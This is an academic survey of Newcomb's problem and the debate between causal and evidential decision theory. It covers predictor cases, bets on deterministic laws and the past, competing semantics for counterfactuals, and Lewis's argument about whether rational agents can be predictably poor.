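
The two-boxer aims to get more than she would by taking one box. Since she believes the opaque box is empty, she aims to get more than nothing, and the first two steps are meant to show that this aim favours neither option. But a committed one-boxer can say that she is aiming for a million.

But the two-boxer seems to have another aim that she can describe without a counterfactual, which is to get the $1,000 in the clear box. Noonan accepts a similar aim in a case from Hume, in which a farmer refuses to help his neighbour with the harvest because he expects no help in return. The farmer can justify his idleness by saying that he wants a day of leisure. Suppose we replace the $1,000 with a day's holiday that the two-boxer values just as much. She can now say that she wants the holiday, which she will get only if she takes both boxes. It would be strange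 if two-boxing were rational for the sake of a holiday but not for money she values equally.

Noonan allows that an agent may have aims besides making as much money as possible, and he could reply that the holiday matters much less than the million she will get if she takes one box. But this means weighing the holiday against the million using conditional probabilities, as EDT does. A causal decision theorist will refuse to weigh them that way, and the principle about aims gives her no new reason to do so.

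The principle is also less neutral than it looks. According to Noonan, an agent justifies an act by saying that if she does it, she will make something she wants true. A one-boxer who finds the million has made it true that she has $1 million. But the million was already in the box, and she would have made the same thing true by taking both boxes. Ignoring this assumes that counterfactuals do not matter.

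### Choosing the worse button

Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, but they think the usual argument for two-boxing relies on a false principle, causal dominance. This principle forbids an option if some other option is better in every state that the agent knows she cannot influence.

One of Spencer and Wells's examples involves the Frustrater, a predictor who tries to leave the agent with an empty box. The agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If the Frustrater expected her to take one of the boxes, he put $100 in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. The boxes together always contain $100, so U(A) and U(B) add up to $100 whatever her credences. At least one of them must therefore be $50 or more, so CDT never recommends the envelope. Yet if she takes a box, it will probably be empty. Spencer and Wells think she is rationally required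 to take the envelope.

This case counts against maximising U, but not against causal dominance, since neither box is better than the envelope in every state. Spencer and Wells introduce the Semi-Frustrater as a case against causal dominance. The agent presses a white or black button with either hand and receives the contents of the box of that colour. The predictor has put $100 in the box he expected her not to choose and nothing in the other. She gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. Because he has scanned only half her brain, he correctly predicts 90% of right-handed presses but only 50% of left-handed ones.

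| | $100 in the white box | $100 in the black box |
|---|---|---|
| White, right hand | $105 | $5 |
| White, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black, right hand | $5 | $105 |
| Black, left hand | $0 | $100 |

Pressing either button with the right hand yields $5 more than pressing it with the left, wherever the money is, so causal dominance rules out using the left. But people who use their left hand average $50, compared with $15 for those who use their right. Spencer and Wells conclude that it is rational to press either button with the left hand and irrational to use the right.

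This argument looks much like the case for one-boxing, so two-boxers who accept it have to explain why they still take both boxes. One difference is that one-boxers usually choose in a room containing more than $1 million, while two-boxers usually choose in a room containing only $1,000. Two-boxers can therefore attribute their smaller winnings to bad luck, but right-handers can't, because everyone who faces the Semi-Frustrater chooses in a room containing $105.

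Spencer and Wells's main explanation is that a quantity matters to rational choice only if the agent can be guided by it. Suppose an agent knows that the middle one of three boxes contains $9, and that one of the other two contains $10 and the other nothing. In one sense she ought to take the box with $10, but she doesn't know which it is, so the rational choice is the middle box. To be guided by a quantity, an agent must be able to know of some option that it maximises the quantity, and she must still be able to know this given that she chooses that option. Spencer and Wells call this stable access.

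An agent may know that another option would pay more, but lose that knowledge by deciding to take it. Suppose she must choose one of four boxes in a row, and she can see $9 in each of the middle two. If a reliable predictor expected her to choose from the left-hand pair, he put $10 in the box on the far right. If he expected her to choose from the right-hand pair, he put $10 in the box on the far left. She expects to take the left-hand $9, so she may well know that there is $10 on the far right. But once she decides to take that box, she has reason to think that he foresaw this and left it empty. Spencer and Wells think she should take one of the $9 boxes.

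In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know how much she will get, but she knows that she would get more by taking both boxes than by taking one. Deciding to take both doesn't undermine this knowledge, so she can be guided by it, and Spencer and Wells conclude that she is rationally required to take both. A one-boxer could deny that she objectively ought to take the option that would in fact pay most, but Spencer and Wells think this has implausible results. On the best alternative view they know of, which the one-boxer Arif Ahmed suggested to them, someone facing the Frustrater objectively ought to take the $40 even when box A contains $100.

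The man in Damascus has no stable access to U, since neither city has the higher U given that he chooses it. If Spencer and Wells are right, facts about U therefore have no bearing on what he should do, so neither city becomes irrational merely because the other has a higher U once he has chosen. The two cities are otherwise alike, so presumably he may choose either. But on their account, what an agent expects to do can still affect which options are rational. In the three-shell example, they think the agent is required to choose J if she is already highly confident that she will, because she then has good reason to think there is nothing under K and L.

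### When the evidence supports no precise credence

One published reply on behalf of CDT is that the theory does not forbid the envelope. To calculate U for boxes A and B, the agent needs a credence about where the $100 is. From the Frustrater's record, she can tell how likely A is to be empty given that she takes it, but not how likely it is to be empty overall. Similarly, if you know that a box contains three blue balls, one of which has a red spot, then a ball drawn at random has a one-in-three chance of having a spot given that it is blue. But if you know nothing about the other balls, you may have no idea how likely a spot is overall. According to this reply, the agent's evidence is too unspecific to justify any precise credence about the money, so U is undefined for both boxes and CDT gives no verdict.

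An option can be rational even though something else is certain to be better, as with the $9 box that lies between a box with $10 and an empty one. So the envelope may still be rational even though, whatever precise credences she adopted, one of the boxes would have a higher U. The case for two-boxing is stronger, because the same option has the higher U whatever credences she adopts.

She could also infer where the money probably is from how likely she is to take each box, as the man in Damascus does with x. The reply gives two objections. The first is that she would be reasoning from "I will probably take A" to "I should take B". The second is that if she knows she follows CDT, she cannot go on expecting to take A, because that expectation leads her to take B. The second seems stronger, since her credences will change as she deliberates. As for the first, if she has good evidence that she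 tends to choose A, she also has good evidence that the money is in B, and it is hard to see why she should ignore this just because she inferred it from a fact about herself.

Even if the reply succeeds against the Frustrater, it does not help with the Semi-Frustrater. Pressing a given button with the right hand is $5 better whatever credences the agent adopts, just as two-boxing is $1,000 better in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist could adopt a cautious rule for agents without precise credences, such as choosing the option whose lowest possible U is highest. If the agent's evidence allows any credence about the money, this rule selects the envelope in the Frustrater case, because the envelope is always worth $40 and either box could have a U of $0. But in the Semi-Frustrater case it selects the right hand, whose lowest possible U is $5, compared with $0 for the left.

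## When the miracle itself changes which option is rational

In Newcomb's problem, the miracle that makes a two-boxer take one box doesn't change how much money is in the boxes. But in other cases, what the agent gets depends on whether anything breaks the laws of nature. Supposing that she chooses differently then means supposing a miracle that changes what her choice is worth.

### Is the theory true?

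In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) begins with a case in which you care only about speaking the truth and are confident that a particular deterministic theory is true. Someone asks you whether the theory is true, and you must answer "yes" or "no". Elga asks whether you are rationally required to answer "yes".

Arif Ahmed has argued that CDT permits you to answer "no" if we evaluate counterfactuals in Lewis's way, even though it seems obvious that you should answer "yes". Williamson and Sandgren (2021) set out the reasoning in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. Suppose the theory is true and you will in fact say "yes". The past and the laws guarantee this, so the nearest world where you say "no" has the same past and a small miracle in your brain. The miracle is an exception to the theory, so the theory is false in that world and your "no" is true. Suppose instead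 that the theory is true and you will in fact say "no". In the nearest world where you say "yes", a miracle has again made the theory false, so your "yes" is false too.

| If the theory is in fact true | You will in fact say "yes" | You will in fact say "no" |
|---|---|---|
| If you said "yes", your answer would be | True | False, because of the miracle |
| If you said "no", your answer would be | True, because of the miracle | False |

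The two rows match, so if the theory is true, both answers would do equally well. But you are not quite certain it is true, and if it is false, "no" will usually be the better answer. CDT's verdict therefore depends entirely on a possibility you think is unlikely.

Suppose your credence in the theory is 0.95, your credence that you will say "yes" is 0.9, and you treat the two as independent. A true answer is worth 1 and a false one 0. Suppose also that if the theory is false, it would be false whichever answer you gave. Then:

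U("yes") = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855

U("no") = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.905

"No" scores 0.05 higher than "yes", whatever you expect to say, because 0.05 is your credence that the theory is false. V is 0.95 for "yes" and 0.05 for "no", so EDT gives the obvious answer, "yes". If we drop the last assumption, a false theory might have been true if you had answered differently. The two answers tie in such cases, so "yes" still never scores higher. Dorr concludes that if the past is fixed, CDT requires you to say "no", as long as you give some credence to the theory being false whichever answer you gave.

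This agent has no reason to keep changing her mind, unlike the man who had an appointment with Death. Dorr describes someone who foresees that she will say "no" and is disappointed, since she will probably be speaking falsely. She says it anyway because she thinks "yes" would be even less likely to be true. In our example, once she is sure she will say "no", U("no") is only 0.05, but U("yes") is 0.

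The antecedent "if I said 'no'" is still plain here, since the late miracle leaves the agent's mind and grounds as they were. But the miracle changes how each answer would turn out in supposed worlds, and under CDT those outcomes determine which answer is rational.

### Ahmed's bet on the past

Another of Ahmed's cases causes trouble in a different way. In the version Kment discusses in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the agent is certain that determinism is true. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and either way she is betting on a proposition P. P is the claim that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the laws of the actual world, guarantees that she keeps her arm down.

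| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Keep arm down | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Raising her arm is $9 better in each column, and she has no influence over yesterday or over what the actual laws are. If p is her credence in P, then on the standard reading of counterfactuals:

U(raise arm) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(keep arm down) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

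So according to CDT, she should raise her arm. But since she is certain of determinism, she knows that P is true if and only if she keeps her arm down. She can therefore be sure that she will lose $1 if she raises it and win $1 if she keeps it down, and that nobody will win or lose $10. If she follows dominance reasoning, she chooses a certain loss over a certain gain. Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep her arm down, and compares raising it to betting that you are not making that very bet.

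A miracle helps produce this result too, but it does not change whether P is true, because P is about the laws of the actual world, and an exception to them in some other world does not alter them. If P is true, it stays true when we suppose that she raises her arm, and in the supposed world she collects $10. CDT gives weight to this $10 although she is certain she will not get it.

Some causal decision theorists may accept this. An agent who raises her arm and loses $1 can say that she would have lost $10 by keeping it down, much as a two-boxer says that she would have got nothing by taking one box. Sandgren and Williamson reply in their earlier paper, *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020), that raising her arm is wishful, because she knows that she could win the $10 only if the laws were different. The usual version of Newcomb's problem does seem different in this respect,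 because a two-boxer who hopes for $1,001,000 is hoping that a fallible predictor has made a mistake, which sometimes happens.

Others deny that the agent faces a genuine decision. James Joyce argues that if each state of the world already settles what she does, then when she works out which state obtains, she is finding out what she will do rather than deciding. Sandgren and Williamson answer with a choice between two bets whose payoffs depend on which of three deterministic hypotheses is true.

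| | Hypothesis 1 (guarantees bet B) | Hypothesis 2 (guarantees bet A) | Hypothesis 3 (guarantees bet A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $0 | −$100 | $200 |
| Bet B | $100 | $0 | $0 |

Barbara is practically certain of hypothesis 2 and Ian of hypothesis 3. If they both take bet A, Barbara will almost certainly lose $100 and Ian will almost certainly win $200. Sandgren and Williamson think that Barbara should take B and Ian should take A, and that a theory with no recommendation for either of them ignores an important difference in what they believe. This is persuasive, because people who believe in determinism still ask for advice, and it is hard to see why they should become unable to decide when they bet on determinism.

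### Why a different kind of supposition may not help

Elga identifies a general obstacle to avoiding both problems by finding a better way to suppose acts. Many decision theories say that an option's value is its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it. EDT and the various forms of CDT differ over how the agent's probabilities change under that supposition. Elga proves that no theory of this kind can satisfy two demands that causal decision theorists will want to make.

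Let D be a deterministic theory that you think more likely to be true than false, and suppose you can raise your hand or keep it down. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand. In the theory problem, raising your hand endorses D, keeping it down denies D, and you care only about being right. In the 1900 problem, you get a large prize if H is true and a small bonus for keeping your hand down. The demands are that you should endorse D in the theory problem and take the bonus in the 1900 problem, however small it is, because you cannot influence what happened in 1900.

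1. Suppose you raise your hand. If D is true, the state of the world in 1900 must have led to this, so H is true. On this supposition, then, D is at most as probable as H.
2. If you should always take the bonus, H must be at least as probable on the supposition that you keep your hand down as on the supposition that you raise it. Otherwise, a large enough prize would outweigh the bonus.
3. Suppose you keep your hand down. D and H cannot both be true, since together they entail that you raise it. On this supposition, then, H is at most as probable as the falsehood of D.
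4. So D is at most as probable on the supposition that you endorse it as its falsehood is on the supposition that you deny it. Endorsing D is therefore no better than denying it, contrary to what we wanted in the theory problem.

The proof does not rely on miracles, so finding a semantics without them is not enough to escape it. Elga also shows why we cannot treat both D and H as independent of the choice. Suppose D has a probability of 0.95 whatever you do. By the first step, H must have a probability of at least 0.95 if you raise your hand. By the third step, H must have a probability of at most 0.05 if you keep it down. So the probability of H must vary with your choice.

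The demand about the theory problem seems harder to give up. If the prize is $1 million, the bonus is $1,000 and you are nearly sure of D, keeping your hand down will almost certainly leave you with only $1,000. Ahmed's bet, in which the agent is certain of determinism, strengthens the case against always following dominance. But someone who gives up dominance here has to explain why it is still a good argument for two-boxing. Elga finds viable ways to reject either demand or to abandon this kind of decision theory, but recommends none of them. The confession in his title is that the appeal of both demands and the theory "makes me wish I did not have to choose".

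### Keeping the laws and changing the past

Dorr holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary. On this view, if you had said that the theory was false, it would still have been true and you would have been wrong, so CDT implies that you should say "yes". It also implies that the agent in Ahmed's bet should keep her arm down. If she had raised it, the state of the universe yesterday would have been slightly different and led to her raising it, so P would have been false.

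Lewis doubted that a deterministic world could stay only slightly different from ours for long, because small differences soon grow into large ones. Dorr replies that our best deterministic theories are continuous. If the past is finite, a lawful world that starts in a state close enough to our world's initial state will stay as close to ours as we like, for as long as we like. The growth of small differences then allows almost identical pasts to lead to very different presents. When someone spins a roulette wheel, for each number there is probably a lawful history that stays very close to ours until the spin and ends with the ball on that number. Dorr thinks the same is true of the firing of neurons, so there should usually be a lawful world where someone chooses differently after an almost unchanged past.

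Some everyday counterfactuals also seem to support keeping the laws. Suppose Frank, the defender of a deterministic law, is giving a talk, and nobody has put a glass of water on his lectern. If the past is held fixed, then had we given him some water, "his whole career would have been devoted to a mistake". Dorr finds this absurd. The result is just as strange for Frank's opponent Nancy, who has spent her career attacking the law and now reluctantly believes it. She wishes she had been right, so in every decision, even what to have for lunch, CDT would recommend whatever she least expected to do, as it does for the man in Damascus.

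The drawback is that the past can now cause the same trouble as the laws. In Kment's version of Ahmed's bet, the agent bets on whether the state the universe was actually in yesterday, together with the laws, guarantees that she keeps her arm down. The payoffs are the same as before. Supposing a slightly different past no longer affects whether she wins, because the bet is about the actual past. If the laws are also held fixed, raising her arm is $9 better in both columns, and CDT again recommends a sure loss of $1.

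Williamson and Sandgren make a similar objection, using the example of a scientist who is convinced of determinism and has excellent evidence for the hypothesis that the universe was once in a particular state. If the past would have been different had she denied the hypothesis, then denying it may seem no worse than endorsing it. Dorr could reply that this works only if the hypothesis is detailed enough to settle, together with the laws, whether she will endorse or deny it. No human could formulate such a hypothesis, because it would have to specify the positions of a vast number of particles to an enormous number of decimal places. Williamson and Sandgren think it does not matter if the case is far-fetched, since Newcomb's problem is too. Kment's version is more troubling for Dorr, because the agent can refer to the actual state of the universe without being able to describe it.

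### Keeping both

Gallow uses a pair of bets to illustrate the choice between changing the laws and changing the past. An agent is certain that there is never a miracle. Bet A pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one, while bet B pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. She should take A. But on Lewis's account, if she takes A and wins $10, she would have won $11 by taking B. If she takes B and wins $1, she would have won nothing by taking A. Bet B is $1 better either way. If the bets are instead on whether the universe began in state c, and she is certain that it did, an account that keeps the laws and changes the past favours bet B for the same reason.

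Gallow wants CDT to recommend bet A both times. He represents the situation with a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that specify how they influence one another. In the first problem, one variable represents which bet the agent takes, another whether there is a miracle, and a third how much she wins. To find what would happen if she took B, we change the first variable, keep the second fixed because her choice has no influence on it, and recalculate the third. There is still no miracle, so she would win $1. In the second problem, the same method leaves the initial conditions unchanged.

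The drawback of Gallow's account is that he has to reject a principle about combining what would have been true. If we kept it, the unchanged laws and initial conditions would imply, for an agent who in fact takes A, that if she had taken B, she would have taken A. Without it, we can no longer think of the supposed situation as a possible world and read off everything that would have been true. The account also doesn't seem able to deal with Ahmed's bet on the past on its own. The agent has no causal influence on P, so we would presumably hold P fixed, and by dominance she should again raise her arm.

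Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways to keep the laws independent of the agent's choice. One is to allow impossible worlds. The nearest world where you say that the theory is false would then have our past and our laws, even though that past and those laws guarantee that you say it is true. Williamson and Sandgren count additional impossibilities as making a world less similar to ours, so one local impossibility lets you choose differently and everything else stays as ordinary as possible.

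Their alternative uses only possible worlds but interprets the question as one about the actual world. When physicists argue about the laws, they want to know what the laws are here, not in some world where they give a different answer. Suppose the theory is true here. If you had said "no", a miracle would have happened in the supposed world, but you would still have been wrong about ours. Williamson and Sandgren admit that this has an odd consequence. Your counterpart in the supposed world says the theory is false, and it is false there, but she loses the bet because we judge it by our laws. Both proposals make U("yes") equal to your credence in the theory, which is 0.95 in our example, and U("no") equal to 0.05.

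Both proposals also leave Ahmed's bet on the past unsolved, since they ensure that P would be the same whatever the agent did. Williamson and Sandgren describe a simpler case with the same difficulty. Someone offers you a bet that costs $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you actually don't. You rarely gamble, so you are confident you will not take it. If we hold fixed what you actually do, CDT recommends taking the bet, which is absurd.

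### Ignoring what the laws rule out

Sandgren and Williamson add a step to CDT to deal with this problem. Before calculating an option's expected value, the agent sets aside any outcome that she knows would break the actual laws, and adjusts her credences to fit. In Ahmed's bet, she sets aside winning $10 by raising her arm and losing $10 by keeping it down. She then expects to lose $1 if she raises it and gain $1 if she keeps it down. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, she doesn't know that any of the four outcomes would break the laws, so she sets nothing aside and still takes both boxes.

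The extra step also helps with a variant of the question about the deterministic theory. Suppose a physicist discovers that if the theory is true, it guarantees that you will say "no". You are still 95% confident of the theory, so under a version of CDT that merely holds the laws fixed, you should still say "yes". But you can be sure that "yes" would be false if you said it. Williamson and Sandgren think you should say "no", and their combined theory gives the same answer because it sets aside the outcome in which you say "yes" and are right. So even someone who cares only about the truth should not always endorse the theory she thinks most likely.

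It is hard to say how sure the agent must be that an outcome would break the laws before she may set it aside. Suppose that in Ahmed's bet she is only 99% confident that P is true if she keeps her arm down, and equally confident that it is false if she raises it. On average, people in her position who raise their arms will lose 89 cents, and those who keep them down will gain 89 cents. If she needs certainty, she has to consider all four outcomes, and she should raise her arm because doing so dominates keeping it down. So a very small loss of confidence reverses the advice. If high confidence is enough, we have to say how high, and why she should ignore a small chance that an outcome is lawful when causal decision theorists usually say not to ignore unlikely outcomes. Sandgren and Williamson remain broadly neutral on this.

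Kment makes a more radical change. He thinks an agent should consider only possible worlds that match the actual world in all the facts her decision does not causally affect, including the laws and the past. Under determinism, only one of her options is compatible with those facts, and she does not know which, so she should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible. If the past and the laws allow her to raise her arm, then under determinism they guarantee that she raises it, so P is false and she loses $1. By the same reasoning, keeping her arm down wins $1.

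On Kment's theory, an agent should follow EDT on the assumption that the laws and the past settle what she does, and CDT on the assumption that they don't. The value of an option is a weighted average of the two assessments, with weights that depend on her beliefs about determinism. She must therefore give up the dominance principle behind two-boxing, at least in its usual form. Kment accepts that his theory disagrees with CDT about some versions of Newcomb's problem. In particular, it seems to follow that an agent who is certain of determinism should take one box. Since EDT favours one box by $979,000 when the predictor is 99% accurate, and CDT favours two by only $1,000, even a modest credence in determinism may be enough to make one-boxing rational. Many two-boxers will think that solving Ahmed's bet doesn't justify accepting this result.

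Kment uses another example to show that causal decision theorists cannot simplify their theory by dropping counterfactuals and just saying that we should do whatever will cause the best results. You and Mary each have a button, and the first press of either will make the world better tomorrow. You know that Mary will press hers tonight. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement, but you have no reason to bother, because the world would have improved anyway. We can only see this by asking what would have happened if you had not pressed yours.

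### Letting the context decide

Whether we hold the laws or the past fixed could depend on which one matters to the decision. Elga considers a theory on which an agent holds the laws fixed when she is betting on the laws, and the distant past fixed when she is betting on the past. This satisfies both demands from the proof, because the agent no longer supposes acts in the same way in both problems. It also fits Holguín and Teitel's suggestion that we may sometimes hold the laws fixed and sometimes the past.

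It is hard to say in general which decisions call for holding the laws fixed and which call for holding the past fixed. Suppose that raising your hand endorses a deterministic theory and also wins you a prize if the world was in the right kind of state in 1900. If we hold the laws fixed, we have to let the past vary, and vice versa, but you care about both. Without a rule for such mixed cases, we seem to be choosing what to hold fixed by first deciding what the agent should do.

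The table compares the accounts on Ahmed's two bets, assuming the agent has no idea which answer the deterministic theory predicts she will give.

| Account | What it holds fixed | Is the theory true? | Bet on the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | The past, until just before the act | "No" | Raise arm |
| Dorr | The laws, and the past approximately | "Yes" | Keep arm down |
| Gallow | Whatever the act does not causally influence | "Yes" | Apparently, raise arm |
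| Williamson and Sandgren, without the extra step | The past, and either the laws or the truth about the actual laws | "Yes" | Raise arm |
| The same, with the extra step | The same, ignoring outcomes known to be unlawful | "Yes" | Keep arm down |
| Kment | All causally unaffected facts, in possible worlds only | "Yes" | Keep arm down |

### Everyday counterfactuals as a test of rational choice

For everyday counterfactuals, such as the one about Nixon and the button, it hardly matters whether a few neurons break a law or the universe had a very slightly different past, because the missiles launch either way. But it matters a great deal to someone betting on the law. A semantics can therefore give the right results for almost all everyday counterfactuals and still lead to bad decisions when we use it to calculate U.

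Dorr resists separating the two, arguing that decisions are so important in our lives that it would be mysterious if ordinary language couldn't express the kind of conditional that matters to them. He also thinks that ordinary usage supports his view, since nobody would say that a glass of water could have made Frank's career a mistake. But even if he is right about English, Kment's reworded bet shows that his reading, too, can lead CDT to recommend a sure loss. Williamson and Sandgren remark that an agent who loses money this way will get little comfort from a theory that fits how people talk.

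Dorr's point about language may also have a simple answer. People rarely make decisions whose results depend on the exact laws of nature or the precise state of the universe yesterday. When they decide whether to take an umbrella, they reach the same answer whether they hold fixed the laws, the past or both, so they have never needed a conditional that distinguishes between these. Gallow allows that the conditionals in a theory of rational choice may differ from the English ones that inspired them. In that case, we should judge them partly by the decisions they lead to. This makes it harder for two-boxers to defend their view just by noting that "if I took both boxes, I would be $1,000 richer" sounds true. They also need to explain why that is the right counterfactual to act on, and why the one that supports raising the agent's arm is not.

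## A predictor who rewards whichever choice is irrational

One-boxers can avoid the dispute about counterfactuals by pointing to the results. They have their millions and two-boxers have their thousands, so if two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich? Lewis, who took the title of his 1981 paper from this taunt, replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, because the predictor had reserved the million for people who would choose irrationally. Lewis took from Gibbard and Harper the moral that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. He called the payment a "pre-reward" to avoid suggesting that the irrational choice causes it.

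One-boxers think one-boxing is rational, so they will not agree that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. But Lewis wondered whether they must at least agree that some predictor could, whatever the correct standard of rationality is. If so, everyone would have to admit that rational people can end up predictably poor, and the taunt would prove nothing. So he tried to invent a predictor who does to followers of EDT what Newcomb's predictor does to followers of CDT. He found, to his regret, that no such predictor is possible.

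### The predictor changes sides

The boxes and the sums are the same as before, but the predictor announces a new policy. He will leave the million if and only if he expects the agent to make whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard. If neither choice is irrational, he will leave nothing. He is as accurate as before, and the agent knows it.

Nobody could carry out this policy, because the same choice would have to be both rational and irrational. If the predictor convinces the agent that he rewards a certain choice, that choice becomes excellent evidence that the agent will get a million, which makes it rational by EDT's standard.

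Lewis's proof goes through the possible cases. Let a be the agent's credence that the million is there given that she takes one box, and b her credence that it is there given that she takes both. Then V(one box) is $1,000,000 × a, and V(two boxes) is $1,000,000 × b + $1,000. So one-boxing is worse if a is below b + 0.001, tied if they are equal, and better if a is above it.

1. Suppose a is below b + 0.001. One-boxing is then irrational, so the predictor leaves the million when he expects one-boxing. But this makes a close to 1 and b close to 0, so a is far above b + 0.001.
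2. Suppose a equals b + 0.001. Neither choice is irrational, so he never leaves the million. But then a and b are both 0, and a is below b + 0.001.
3. Suppose a is above b + 0.001. Two-boxing is then irrational, so he leaves the million when he expects two-boxing. But this makes a close to 0 and b close to 1, so a is far below b + 0.001.

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the figures are as follows.

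| If this choice were irrational | He would leave the million on expecting | V(one box) | V(two boxes) | So the irrational choice would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | One box | $990,000 | $11,000 | Two-boxing |
| Neither | Neither | $0 | $1,000 | One-boxing |
| Two-boxing | Two boxes | $10,000 | $991,000 | One-boxing |

Lewis does not say how accurate the predictor has to be for the proof to work, but we can calculate it. Suppose he is right with probability r, whichever choice the agent makes. In the first case, a is r and b is 1 − r, so a is below b + 0.001 only if r is below 0.5005. In the third case, a is 1 − r and b is r, so a is above b + 0.001 only if r is below 0.4995. The second case fails whatever r is. The policy is therefore impossible if r is at least 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

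A predictor who is usually wrong has the opposite problem. If he is right only 1% of the time and tries to reward irrational choices, the million nearly always goes to people who choose rationally. Either choice could then be the rational one, because he would usually reward whichever one was, so his announcement doesn't settle which it is. The usually accurate predictor is rather like the sentence "this sentence is false", which we cannot consistently call true or false, while the usually wrong one is rather like "this sentence is true", which we can consistently call either.

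The size of the reward matters too. If the accurate predictor offered only $1,000 instead of $1 million, he could reward one-boxing without making it rational by EDT's standard, because V(one box) would be $990 and V(two boxes) would be $1,010. One-boxers would average $20 less than two-boxers, so they could not taunt two-boxers for being poorer.

### Why the same policy works against CDT

A predictor could leave the million exactly when he expects a choice that is irrational by CDT's standard, which gives us Newcomb's problem. Two-boxing has a U $1,000 higher than one-boxing however confident the agent is of the million, so one-boxing stays irrational by CDT's standard no matter how much the predictor rewards it.

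Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, objects to saying that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, because the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing whether or not it is rational. In the standard problem, a policy of rewarding irrationality would favor the same choice. The two policies would favor different choices if the clear box contained only a $1,000 fine, so that CDT required one-boxing. Newcomb's predictor would still leave the million for people he expected to take one box, while a predictor who rewarded irrationality would leave it for people he expected to take both. So whether "if one-boxing were rational, I would be rich" is true may depend on which policy the predictor has.

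### An agent who is sure she will be rational

When Lewis presented his proof, someone suggested that the new problem was possible. In the suggested case, an agent is certain she will do what EDT recommends. She concludes that the predictor has almost certainly left nothing, and that she should therefore take both boxes and get her $1,000. One-boxing would then be irrational by EDT's standard, as in the first case, and the predictor would be rewarding it. According to the proof, a must be close to 1 in this case. But a is a fraction whose denominator is her credence that she will take one box, so a is undefined if that credence is 0.

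Lewis answered that an agent who is certain what she will do is no longer deliberating. V(one box) is also undefined for her, so EDT cannot classify one-boxing as irrational. If she is still deliberating, she must be unsure of something about herself, such as what she believes, what she wants, or which standard of rationality she will follow. He thought the last was the most plausible in this case, but then she is not certain that she will do what EDT recommends.

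Being almost certain would not help her either. If she is 99.9% sure that she will take both boxes, a is defined, and it is about 0.99 when the predictor rewards one-boxing. EDT then recommends one box, even though she is nearly sure that the million is missing. By EDT's standard, she was wrong to infer "I should take both boxes" from "the million is probably missing", as a causal decision theorist would.

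Lewis's proof assumes that she knows which choice is irrational by EDT's standard. Suppose she hasn't worked this out and thinks each choice is equally likely to be the irrational one. Then a and b are both 0.5, V(one box) is $500,000 and V(two boxes) is $501,000, so one-boxing is irrational. A predictor who has done the calculation can leave the million for one-boxers without contradiction. If she did the calculation herself, the contradiction would return. This fits Lewis's conclusion that choices that are irrational by EDT's standard cannot be richly pre-rewarded "unless by surprise". He added that two-boxers in Newcomb's problem could not plead surprise, since they knew what to expect.

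### What does the asymmetry prove?

If the agent's credences are accurate, EDT defines V(one box) as what people in her position who take one box receive on average. So EDT always recommends the option whose takers do best on average, whatever the predictor does. One-boxers may say that the failure of Lewis's attempt counts in favour of EDT, because its followers never have to explain why they knowingly chose the option that leaves people poor, but this follows from how EDT defines value.

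CDT also has a built-in connection with riches, since no choice can be irrational by its standard when the agent knows that it would make her richer than the alternative. We can show this with another impossible benefactor. Suppose the agent may take one of two opaque boxes, and $1,000 is taped to the lid of the first. The benefactor announces that he has put $1 million in whichever box it is irrational to take by CDT's standard, or in neither if neither is irrational. If taking the first box were irrational, the million would be in it, and taking it would be rational. The same goes for the second box. If neither were irrational, both would be empty, and the $1,000 would make it irrational to take the second. So the benefactor cannot have done what he announced.

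EDT and CDT each exclude a different kind of story. Which exclusion matters depends on whether we should care about what people who make a choice usually get or what this agent would get by making it. This supports Lewis's view that the two sides are at a standoff.

Following EDT is also associated with greater riches only among people who have the same evidence when they choose. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) describes a game with two transparent cups. The right-hand cup always contains $10. The left-hand cup contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take only that cup, and nothing if the predictor expected the player to take both. One player, Fred, sees the $100 and takes only that cup. Both EDT and CDT recommend taking both cups, because the player can see what is in them. Yet people like Fred will usually end up richer than people who follow either theory, and anyone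 can foresee this before the game starts.

Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Why ain'cha rich?* uses another example, from Frank Arntzenius, against the taunt in its title. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win. If he says you will win, followers of EDT prefer winning $2 to winning $1, and if he says you will lose, they prefer losing $1 to losing $2. They therefore bet on the Red Sox either way, and lose an average of 70 cents a game. Schwarz says CDT recommends the Yankees, which earns an average of 70 cents a game.

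According to Schwarz, Arif Ahmed replies that EDT's followers do not do foreseeably worse here, because what counts is what an agent can foresee from her evidence when she chooses. An agent who knows she will win her bet can foresee getting more by betting on the Red Sox. Schwarz thinks that judging decision rules by this standard just means checking whether they agree with EDT, which makes the taunt a circular argument for EDT.

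### Did everyone have the same opportunities?

People who fly first class are usually richer than people who fly economy, but Schwarz points out that this is no reason to buy a first-class ticket. Two-boxers say the taunt relies on a similarly unfair comparison. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* makes the point with a game in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. Suppose blue-eyed players tend to take one box and green-eyed players tend to take both. The one-boxers will be far richer, but each of them gives up $1,000 every time she plays. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might use a brain scan to detect a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. Wells thinks one-boxers then owe their wealth to that property, just as the blue-eyed players owe theirs to their eye color.

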